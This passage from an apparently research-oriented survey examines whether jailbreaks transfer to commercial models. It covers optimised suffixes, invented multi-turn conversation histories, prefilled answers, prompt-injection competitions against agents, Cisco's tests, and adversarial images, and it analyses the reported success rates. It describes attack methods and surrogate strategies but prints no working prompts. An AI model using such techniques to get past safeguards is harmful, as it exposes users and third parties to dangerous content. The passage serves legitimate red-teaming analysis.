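Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attack to each model. They wrote a prompt by hand, added a suffix, and changed the suffix at random, keeping any change that made the model more likely to begin by agreeing. This method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token, not its gradients. OpenAI's API revealed some of those probabilities, so they could search directly on GPT-4o, a closed model, and succeeded on all 50 requests in their test. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

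A company can sometimes block such a search without retraining its model. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that used an OpenAI API setting for making chosen tokens more or less likely. Both attacks stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the probabilities reported by the API. The developer of an open-weight model cannot remove a feature from copies that people have already downloaded.

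Anthropic's API did not reveal token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude with an attack built on GPT-4. It worked on close to 100% of requests to Claude 2.0 and on none of those to Claude 2.1, the next version. Testing only one version would have given a misleading picture of how well attacks on GPT-4 transfer to Claude.

The researchers whose suffix attack failed on Claude 2.1 succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet, a later model, using a prompt and a suffix from GPT-4 Turbo, so Claude's resistance did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Claude 2.1 was also vulnerable to a different attack. The API let users write the first words of Claude's answer, and an attack using that feature scored 100%. That score is too high because the judge marked several harmless answers as harmful, a problem the researchers saw on no other model. They could not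 have found this weakness by replaying suffixes from an open model, since it depended on a feature of Anthropic's own service.

### What further training does to a suffix

Companies keep training their models between versions, and some let customers train them further. A suffix made before such training may not work afterwards. The clearest test is in *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence. It fine-tuned three open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It then tried suffixes made on the original models against the fine-tuned ones, and their success rate fell to zero.

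This shows that a small change to a model can disable existing suffixes, but not that fine-tuning usually does so. Du and colleagues trained the additional weights specifically to defeat suffix attacks. The weights steer the search towards either a suffix that does not work or one containing rare tokens that the defender can recognise. A customer who fine-tunes a model on insurance forms is not trying to block suffixes, so old ones might survive that training much better.

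The old suffixes stopped working entirely on the adapted models, but searches for new ones still sometimes succeeded. Du and colleagues ran five attacks on the adapted models and obtained jailbreaks in 8.27% of attempts, compared with 53% on the original models. Their headline success rate is lower, at 1%, because it excludes every jailbreak that contained enough of the rare tokens for the defender to trace it. One of the five attacks produced jailbreaks in 30% of attempts, all of them traceable.

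Further training can even make it easier to search for new suffixes. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B and found that extra safety training made the search easier for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Testing a retrained model only with old suffixes could miss this. A published suffix may therefore fail on a commercial model because of the company's latest round of training, but the failure is weak evidence that the training made the model harder to attack.

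### Results on models from 2025

By 2025, simply replaying suffixes on leading closed models mostly failed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to optimise suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B, then replayed them on seven other models. They made some suffixes for a single task and others to work across tasks.

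| Model | Suffix for one task | Suffix for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the surrogate | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with a 7.7% success rate for the suffixes made for many tasks. Within the Qwen family, suffixes made for one task lost more than half their success, while those made for many tasks lost about a quarter on Qwen3-32B. A suffix that has to work in varied situations probably depends less on the details of one model. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, and hidden instructions differ from harmful requests typed by a user, so these rates cannot be used as jailbreak rates.

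Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Their attack targets any answer with the intended harmful meaning, rather than one fixed opening phrase. It builds suffixes from words that fit naturally after the request, which makes them short and readable. The stronger version, SRA+, uses Vicuna 7B as a surrogate. It succeeded on an average of 99.71% of requests across 26 open models, but its success rate was much lower on the closed ones.

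| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 16.33% | 0% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, transferred | 31.33% | 0% |
| TAP, in which another model rewrites the request | 43.33% | 0% |
| SRA | 44.33% | 1.67% |
| SRA+ | 46.67% | 18.67% |

Lian and colleagues found that SRA+ worked on GPT-5 using a surrogate from 2023, while six older attacks, including some in ordinary language, all scored zero. Testing only the older attacks would have made GPT-5 look immune to attacks of this kind. The two columns also rank the attacks differently. On GPT-4.1, SRA+ beat TAP by only about three points, and almost a sixth of the requests worked without any attack.

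Part of the gain on GPT-5 came from changing how many tokens the program adds to the suffix at once. The attack succeeded on 1.67% of requests when the program added one token at a time, and on 16.67%, 18.67% and 16% when it added two, four and eight. The headline figure of 18.67% slightly overstates the attack's success because it is the best of four settings tried on GPT-5 itself. That effect is much too small to explain the advantage of adding several tokens at once.

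Lian and colleagues accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which adds its own content filters. They report that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer before a filter blocked it, and they regard this as the main reason for the low success rate. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter. It is hard to know from outside how often GPT-5 itself would have complied. The 18.67% success rate is for GPT-5 combined with Azure's filters, and it could be different in ChatGPT, which has other safeguards.

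### New papers that test old models

Many new suffix attacks still have their best reported results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family on which Zou and colleagues had the most success in 2023. Xu and colleagues used three methods to make one suffix each on Vicuna 7B, then tried all three suffixes on four closed models.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
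| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG, an improved version | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

TAO-Attack changes the search objective, first penalising suffixes that lead the model to agree and then refuse, and later penalising answers that repeat the opening phrase but contain nothing harmful. This made a large difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo but very little elsewhere, and on Gemini 2 Flash TAO-Attack did no better than I-GCG. The test requests included the 25 that Xu and colleagues had used to make the suffix, so even the low rates may slightly overstate the attack's success.

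The surrogate probably explains some of this pattern. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 Turbo is one of the most favourable tests. An improvement on it could mean that the attack has become better at exploiting what the two models share. To show that the attack transfers better in general, researchers need to test it on targets less closely related to Vicuna.

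In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) avoided that connection by training a small model on 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The trained model produced new suffixes in a fraction of a second. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. Its main competitor, an earlier suffix generator called AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 98% and 1% on the same two models. Training AmpleGCG-Plus on Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes as well raised its rate on GPT-4o to 22%, so the choice of surrogates mattered a great deal here too.

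These rates allow 100 different suffixes for each request and count a success if any of them works. For the open model Llama 2 13B, Rajput and Subramanyam also reported that one suffix succeeded on 5% of requests, 25 on 73% and 100 on 96%. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K would give 72% for 25 tries and over 99% for 100, close to the measured rates. Most of the attack's success on that model therefore comes from repeated tries. On the same assumptions, 45% on GPT-4o after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.6% per try. Some requests are easier than others, so the true chance for a typical request could be higher or lower.

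Repeating an attack is easy on an open model but riskier on a closed one, where the company may notice an account that sends the same harmful request with 100 different endings. Yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in the quality of answers. Rajput and Subramanyam asked four researchers to rate answers that their automatic judge had marked as successful. Answers from the older generator averaged 3.62 out of 5 for relevance to the request, compared with 4.62 for answers from their own generator, and many of the older generator's successes contained little that an attacker could use.

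*SALSA* appeared in 2026, the year after OpenAI released GPT-5, but its closed targets were still GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Old targets are useful because a new attack is easiest to compare with earlier ones on the model that the earlier papers used. Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo have been fairly stable. Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded against it 34.3% of the time in 2023 and 30% in Xu and colleagues' test, although the requests and scoring differed. But comparing attacks on an old model does not show whether they threaten the systems that people use now.

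In Lian and colleagues' tests, transferred Greedy Coordinate Gradient suffixes roughly doubled the success rate of a plain request on GPT-4.1, from 16.33% to 31.33%, but failed on GPT-5. Results on an older model can therefore differ sharply from those on a newer one. The newest closed models in any of these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so there is no measured success rate for the leading models of late 2026. That rate may not be zero, since SRA+ succeeded on GPT-5 after every older attack in the same test had failed.

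## Jailbreaks in ordinary language replayed on commercial models

Most jailbreaks use ordinary sentences to put a harmful request in a context where the model is more willing to answer. Finding them doesn't require gradients, so researchers can either replay attacks found on an open-weight model or repeat the whole search on a closed one. They have done both on closed models from 2025 and 2026, sometimes with far higher success rates than optimised suffixes achieve.

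### How ContextualJailbreak writes its conversations

*ContextualJailbreak*, a study from May 2026, uses a program that writes both sides of a conversation between a user and an assistant, then sends it to the target model in one API call. In this conversation, the target seems to have cooperated for several turns before the user makes the harmful request. Someone using a chat app cannot normally do this, because the app lets users write only their own side.

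A small open model, Qwen3-8B, writes each conversation and can draw on earlier attempts and their scores. The target model replies, and Qwen3-8B screens out clear refusals. A larger open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, then scores the remaining replies from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The program stops when a reply scores 5 or after 100 attempts.

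The researchers used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, on subjects including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. They ran the program on four open models, of which gpt-oss-120B was the hardest to jailbreak. That model gave no answer scoring 4 or more to the plain requests, but with the program's conversations it gave one for 40% of requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. Qwen3-8B gave an answer scoring 4 or more for every request within 10 attempts.

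The conversation format seems to make the attacks more effective. Averaged over the four open models, 90% of the attacks scored 5 when sent as conversations, compared with 29% when the researchers put the same text into a single user message. But the program had searched for text that works as a conversation, so the comparison favours that format. A search for single messages might have found more effective ones.

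### Forty conversations on five closed models

The researchers took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five closed models. The same judge scored the answers.

| Target | Score of 0 | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 40 | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4 of 40 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 40 | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 40 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
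| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 40 | 15% | 5% |

The attack transferred to all five models, but usually in a weaker form. Every conversation had scored 5 on the surrogate, and even on GPT-4o mini only 11 of the 40 scored 5 again. On GPT-5, 21 of the 28 successes scored 4. If the judge scored every answer one point too high, GPT-5's success rate would fall from 70% to 17.5%. The paper's scores for GPT-5 add up to 39 answers instead of 40, but one missing answer makes little difference.

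The 70% success rate on GPT-5 is far above the 18.67% that the best suffix attack reached in Lian and colleagues' tests. The invented history may have helped, and Microsoft's filters may have lowered the rates in the earlier tests. Plain wording alone does not explain the difference, because TAP also uses ordinary language and never worked on GPT-5 in those tests.

An attacker starting with a list of harmful requests would probably succeed less than 70% of the time on GPT-5, because the researchers replayed only conversations that had already worked on gpt-oss-120B, where 72% of the 50 requests reached a score of 5. If the rest would have failed on GPT-5, the success rate over all 50 would be about 0.72 × 0.70, or 50%. This estimate is approximate because 72% of 50 is 36 requests, but the researchers replayed 40 conversations without explaining the difference. Some requests may have supplied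 more than one conversation.

*ContextualJailbreak* gives no success rate for the same requests sent to the closed models without the attack. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, might have answered some of them anyway, as GPT-4.1 did with about a sixth of the unmodified requests in Lian and colleagues' tests. The attack's contribution to the 90% success rate is therefore unknown.

Another weakness is that the same model, gpt-oss-120B, was both the surrogate and the judge of which conversations had succeeded. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, the search will have favoured conversations that produce such answers, and the judge may overrate them again when a closed model gives them. The researchers left checks by people and other judges to future work. But such errors probably do not explain Claude's low rates, since most of its answers were outright refusals, which are easy to recognise.

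With only 40 conversations, each counts for 2.5 percentage points and the margin of error is wide. The large gap between Claude and the other models is still unlikely to be due to chance. But Opus and Sonnet differ by only one conversation, seven successes against six, which is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the larger Claude model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

### Whether a shared developer explains the result

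*ContextualJailbreak* says that the attacks transferred outside the model family used to develop them. This is true for Gemini and Claude, but OpenAI made gpt-oss-120B as well as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, and it may have trained them in similar ways. A similar link between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 may have helped the 2023 suffixes transfer.

Of the 40 conversations, 28 worked on GPT-5 and 28 on Gemini 3 Flash. If a shared developer were the main reason for the transfer, more should have worked on GPT-5. A high transfer rate therefore does not require a shared developer.

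GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had equal transfer rates, but the shared developer may still have made GPT-5 more vulnerable to these conversations, because Gemini models may be easier to jailbreak in general. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the technology company Cisco, found that attacks over several turns succeeded 73.35% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 24.68% on GPT-5.4. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 differ in the same direction, one would expect GPT-5 to have the lower transfer rate without the shared developer. Replaying conversations developed on Meta's Llama against the same five models would help to show whether the shared developer made a difference.

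### Choosing a surrogate

The researchers also replayed conversations between the four open models. The table gives the percentage that scored 4 or 5.

| Developed on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | |

Jailbreak conversations developed on gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but only 2% of those developed on Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B. A researcher who used only one of these models as a surrogate would have concluded that the attacks transfer widely if it was gpt-oss-120B, or that they hardly transfer to a well-defended model if it was the smaller Qwen3-8B.

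The paper recommends larger open models as surrogates, but the table only partly supports this. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than gpt-oss-20B, yet its conversations succeeded less often on gpt-oss-120B (6%) than those from gpt-oss-20B (24%). A surrogate's resistance to attack seems to matter more than its size. In the researchers' tests of five kinds of attack, the attacks succeeded more often on average against Llama 3.1 70B than against gpt-oss-20B.

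Conversations from the most resistant surrogate, gpt-oss-120B, did best of the three sets only on gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI also made. They did worst on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-8B. The conversations that worked best on gpt-oss-120B came from gpt-oss-20B. This fits the idea that attacks transfer better between models from the same developer, but these were also the two most resistant models, so the table cannot separate the effect of a shared developer from that of resistance.

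### Transfer between models in public competitions

Two large competitions offer more evidence on the strength of the surrogate, although they mostly concern AI agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the first with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The contest covered messages typed to the agent and prompt injection.

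*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports that attacks transferred better when they came from models that were harder to break. Attacks found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 transferred particularly well. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker needed to change only the harmful task, got the closed model Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios and the open model Llama 3.3 70B to do so in 33%.

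Gray Swan's next competition tested only prompt injection, and attackers also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each of the 13 models and on two others.

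| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% (about 67) worked on Opus. The full set included 44 attacks that people had originally found on Opus, at least half of which worked again. Without those 44, the rate would be at most about 1.7%. At the other extreme, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Nova 1 Premier is a closed model, so being closed did not in itself make a model resistant.

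Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain some of this pattern. In the main rounds, competitors broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios but Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, so the attacks that worked on Opus come mostly from scenarios that may be easy on any model. Comparing attacks that worked on different models within the same scenarios would show how much of the pattern remains. *ContextualJailbreak* has the same problem, because the requests that gpt-oss-120B fully complied with may also be the easier ones.

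Competitors could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model to attack another, which would make the models look more alike. These figures, like most in this area, describe models without all of their usual protection. The researchers asked companies to switch off filters they would otherwise have applied through their APIs. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the paper's co-authors, and Anthropic had proposed the competition.

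The competition's results are discouraging for researchers who can develop attacks only on open models. The attacks that transferred best came from closed models, while attacks developed on an easily broken open model such as Qwen3 VL failed on the most resistant models. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A new closed model tested with such a set could look safe even though an attack developed on a more resistant model would still work.

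### Cisco's tests of open and closed models

Researchers can avoid choosing a surrogate by running the whole attack procedure on the closed model. Cisco did this after testing open models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues sent 1,024 single-turn attacks to each of eight open models. They also ran multi-turn attacks, in which an automated attacker adapted to the model's answers. In a later study, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn attacks each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They counted two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast as separate models.

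The table gives attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Access | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.19% | 11.16% |
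| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn ones on all eight open models, with average success rates of 64.21% and 13.11%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the rates in their results table differ by factors of about 1.7 to 8.5.

The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no closed model withstood every multi-turn attack. A test that uses only single-message attacks would therefore miss a large weakness in many closed models as well as open ones.

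But the pattern reversed in all three of Amazon's Nova models. The rate for Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower under multi-turn attacks. In a post comparing the two studies, Cisco nevertheless says that the pattern from open models "holds in closed ones" and calls the weakness a structural property of today's leading models. Those claims are too strong, because three of 15 models showed the opposite pattern.

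Extra turns cannot by themselves make a model safer, because an attacker with several turns can always begin with an attack that works in one. Given the reversal, the single-turn and multi-turn tests must have differed in other ways, such as the harmful content they requested or the techniques they used. The gap between the two rates on any model reflects those differences as well as the effect of a longer conversation.

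Extra attempts probably account for some of the increase on the other models. Single-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 24% of the time, close to the model's multi-turn rate. The turns of a conversation are not independent attempts, so this does not show that extra attempts alone explain the result. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn attacks into their parts, notes more generally that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or simply more attempts.

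A single technique can also produce most of the increase in successful attacks from single-turn to multi-turn attempts. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make payments that the agents' rules did not permit. At three middle levels of difficulty, one category of attack went from 1 success in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Successes in the other five categories combined rose only from 9 to 18. Cisco's results on open models were more even across techniques. On Mistral Large 2, for example, each of five multi-turn strategies succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time.

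Cisco's explanation for the differences between companies held up less well for closed models. Chang and colleagues found the smallest increase in Google's Gemma 3 1B, which they linked to Google's attention to safety, and large increases in models from companies that, in their view, put capabilities first. Cisco reports a similar link among closed models, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of that group, at 55 points. Gemma 3 1B was also by far the smallest model in the first study, which may have affected its result. In Google's case, at least, the open model was evidently a poor guide to the closed one.

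A single closed model can give very different results at different settings. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on. That difference is larger than the gap between many of the models in either study, so a result for Grok 4.1 Fast means little unless the researcher states the setting.

The two studies used different numbers of single-turn prompts, and the later one had only about 97 multi-turn conversations per model, so small differences between open and closed models should carry little weight. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems from such attacks, which gives it an interest in finding weaknesses. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that finished products have.

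This last point may help explain why closed models look much safer in some other tests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. But in Cisco's tests the ranges largely overlapped, with multi-turn rates of 26% to 93% for open models and 8% to 88% for closed ones. Filters and monitoring could account for much of the difference, though the type of request may matter too. Davies said that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that every system tested was eventually jailbroken.

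### The claim that small-model jailbreaks reach frontier systems

People still describe current attacks as transferring directly from small open models. In September 2026, Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, appeared on the CyberScoop podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The episode's description mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but it names no study.

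The underlying research is probably the 2023 work on suffixes by Zou, Fredrikson and colleagues, which closely fits the description. If so, the frontier systems were models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer results are less simple because the conversations replayed on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came from a fairly large and resistant open model.

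## Altered images shown to commercial chat models

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images as well as text, so an attacker can alter an image instead of rewording a prompt. Models that take both and answer in text are called vision-language models. Images optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests rarely work on any model except the one used to make them. But images optimised to make a model misidentify what they show, such as describing a butterfly as a man asleep among cats, worked on leading commercial models more than half the time in 2026 tests of the best attacks.

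### Pictures meant to make a model obey

Many open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called the projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models. Most came from the Prismatic family, whose members combine different encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could check which shared parts helped an attack transfer between models.

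Their method resembles the search for text suffixes, but it changes pixels instead of tokens and aims at a whole harmful answer instead of its opening words. The program looks for the picture that minimises

L(image) = −Σ log p(harmful answer | harmful request, image),

where the sum covers many pairs of requests and answers, and every model under attack. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and useful the models' answers were.

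The attack always worked on the model it was made on. It took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, and a single picture worked with many different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues then showed the same pictures to other models and saw little or no effect, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. A picture made on eight models at once broke all eight, about as quickly as it would have broken one, but failed on every model outside the group. In 2016, by contrast, using several surrogates had made targeted attacks on Clarifai more successful.

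The exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model.

| Model shown the picture | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | About 15% to 30% | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Same starting point, but with the projector first trained alone | | No transfer |

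A picture made by attacking eight near-copies together usually raised the score of a ninth almost to the maximum. It still failed on the model whose projector was first trained alone.

An outsider does not have eight near-copies of GPT-5 or Claude. The finding is more worrying for a company that lightly retrains an open-weight model and sells access to it, because attackers can download the original. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images of this kind are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

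### Why a change inside a network may not transfer

Some of the same researchers later proposed an explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish between changing a network's input and changing its representation, the list of numbers that stands for the input inside the network. They start with a simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the representation of the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns it into an output. A second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw gives the same output for every input, even though its representation is different. Q is a matrix that can, for example, rotate the representation.

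Suppose the first network represents a picture as (3, 5) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (5, 3), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. If an attacker alters the picture so that the first network represents it as (7, 5), the second represents it as (5, 7), and both outputs rise to 7. But if the attacker directly adds 4 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises to 7 while the second's stays at 3.

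The general case works in the same way. For a change δ to the input, the second network gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w · φ(x + δ),

which is exactly what the first network gives, so the attack transfers fully. For a change δ to the representation, it gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ).

The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a change of fixed length, the attacker does most damage to the first network by pointing δ in the same direction as w. The share of that damage that reaches the second network is then

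R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. If Q is a random rotation or reflection and the representation has H numbers, the average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). An H of 4,096 is common in language models with about seven billion parameters. It gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.012, so on average only about 1.2% of the effect carries over. Half the time it even pushes the output in the wrong direction.

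An attacker can't realistically hope for a lucky rotation. At H = 4,096, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion, according to a bound in the paper. As H grows, the chance of a large effect falls exponentially, but the average size of the effect falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√H. Gupta and colleagues mistakenly describe the size itself as falling exponentially.

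Experiments on real networks were broadly consistent with this. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel changes made to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often. Changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though some at the first layer did.

The language-model tests used soft prompts, which are adjustable lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. Soft prompts made on one model rarely worked on an independently developed one. But among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned in different ways, soft prompts made on one version often worked just as well on another. The representations in those versions pointed in almost the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The soft prompts were also unreliable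 on the models they were made for, so their failures on other models are weaker evidence that such attacks don't transfer.

The theorem shows perfect transfer only between networks that compute the same function, and different real models do not. When Gupta and colleagues made text suffixes using pairs of Prismatic models, the suffixes' success rate on the other 14 models ranged from 0% to 100%. Changes to the input can transfer, but the theorem does not predict how often they will.

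### Whether a picture counts as input

Applying this theorem to pictures raises a difficulty because, taken literally, the theorem gives no reason for altered pictures to transfer worse than altered text. A picture is an input, and every vision-language model receives the same pixels.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture is input for the vision encoder but acts as interference for the language model, which learned from text and receives the picture as numbers in a format peculiar to the projector. When they compared how pairs of models represented 100 pictures just after the projector, they found no similar pair. Attacks that skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers entering the language model did transfer, which suggests that the projector usually prevents transfer. The earlier failure on the model whose projector had first trained alone also supports this explanation.

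Another group had also failed to transfer such pictures between Chameleon models. This result fits the explanation less well, because these models process pictures and text together from the start and have no projector of this kind. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent pictures differently from one another, but they did not test this.

Schaeffer and colleagues had offered a different explanation, in which the program has so many possible pictures to choose from that it can always find one that exploits quirks of the attacked models, even eight at once. A suffix of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions, while the number of possible pictures of the size they used has about 1.9 million digits. The number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks that change what a model sees also have an enormous choice of pictures, yet they transfer well.

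### Pictures meant to be seen as something else

These attacks start with two pictures, a source and a target. The attacker changes the source slightly so that a commercial model describes it as if it were the target. The surrogates are open vision encoders, usually versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The program changes the pixels to minimise

1 − (1/N) · Σ cos(zₙ(altered source), zₙ(target)),

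where zₙ is the representation produced by the nth of N encoders and cos measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The commercial model plays no part until the picture is finished.

M-Attack (2025) compares random crops of the pictures instead of whole pictures. Two attacks from 2026 build on it. PRAF-Attack (Wang, Ma and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*) starts with a coarse version of the target, adds detail in stages, and matches some of the encoders' middle layers as well as the last. O-Attack (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, *One Attack to Fool Them All*) uses several late layers and also matches captions of the target.

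The theorem fits these successes if applied only to the vision encoder. The attacker only has to make the encoder treat a butterfly as a man in bed, and pixels are the encoder's ordinary input. The language model then works normally and describes what the encoder passes on. Using a picture to force obedience is harder, because the picture must push the language model into unusual behaviour through a projector that differs from model to model.

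Nie and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders inside two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InternVL, and found similar representations in the late layers. Their measure ignores rotations, so it shows whether two encoders represent the same pictures as similar, even if they store the information differently. An attack on pixels needs that kind of similarity, whereas an attack on the representation also needs the stored numbers to match. But the comparison used ordinary photographs, so the encoders may still differ on altered ones. Outsiders cannot look inside GPT or Claude to make the same comparison, so for closed models this explanation remains an inference from the success rates.

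### Success rates in 2026

Both studies used 1,000 pairs of source and target images. Each model described the altered source and the target, and a judge model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5. The table gives success rates on closed models, in per cent.

| Model | M-Attack, tested by Wang and colleagues | PRAF-Attack | M-Attack, tested by Nie and colleagues | O-Attack |
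|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 92.5 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0 | 60.8 | 29.1 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7 | 76.5 | | |
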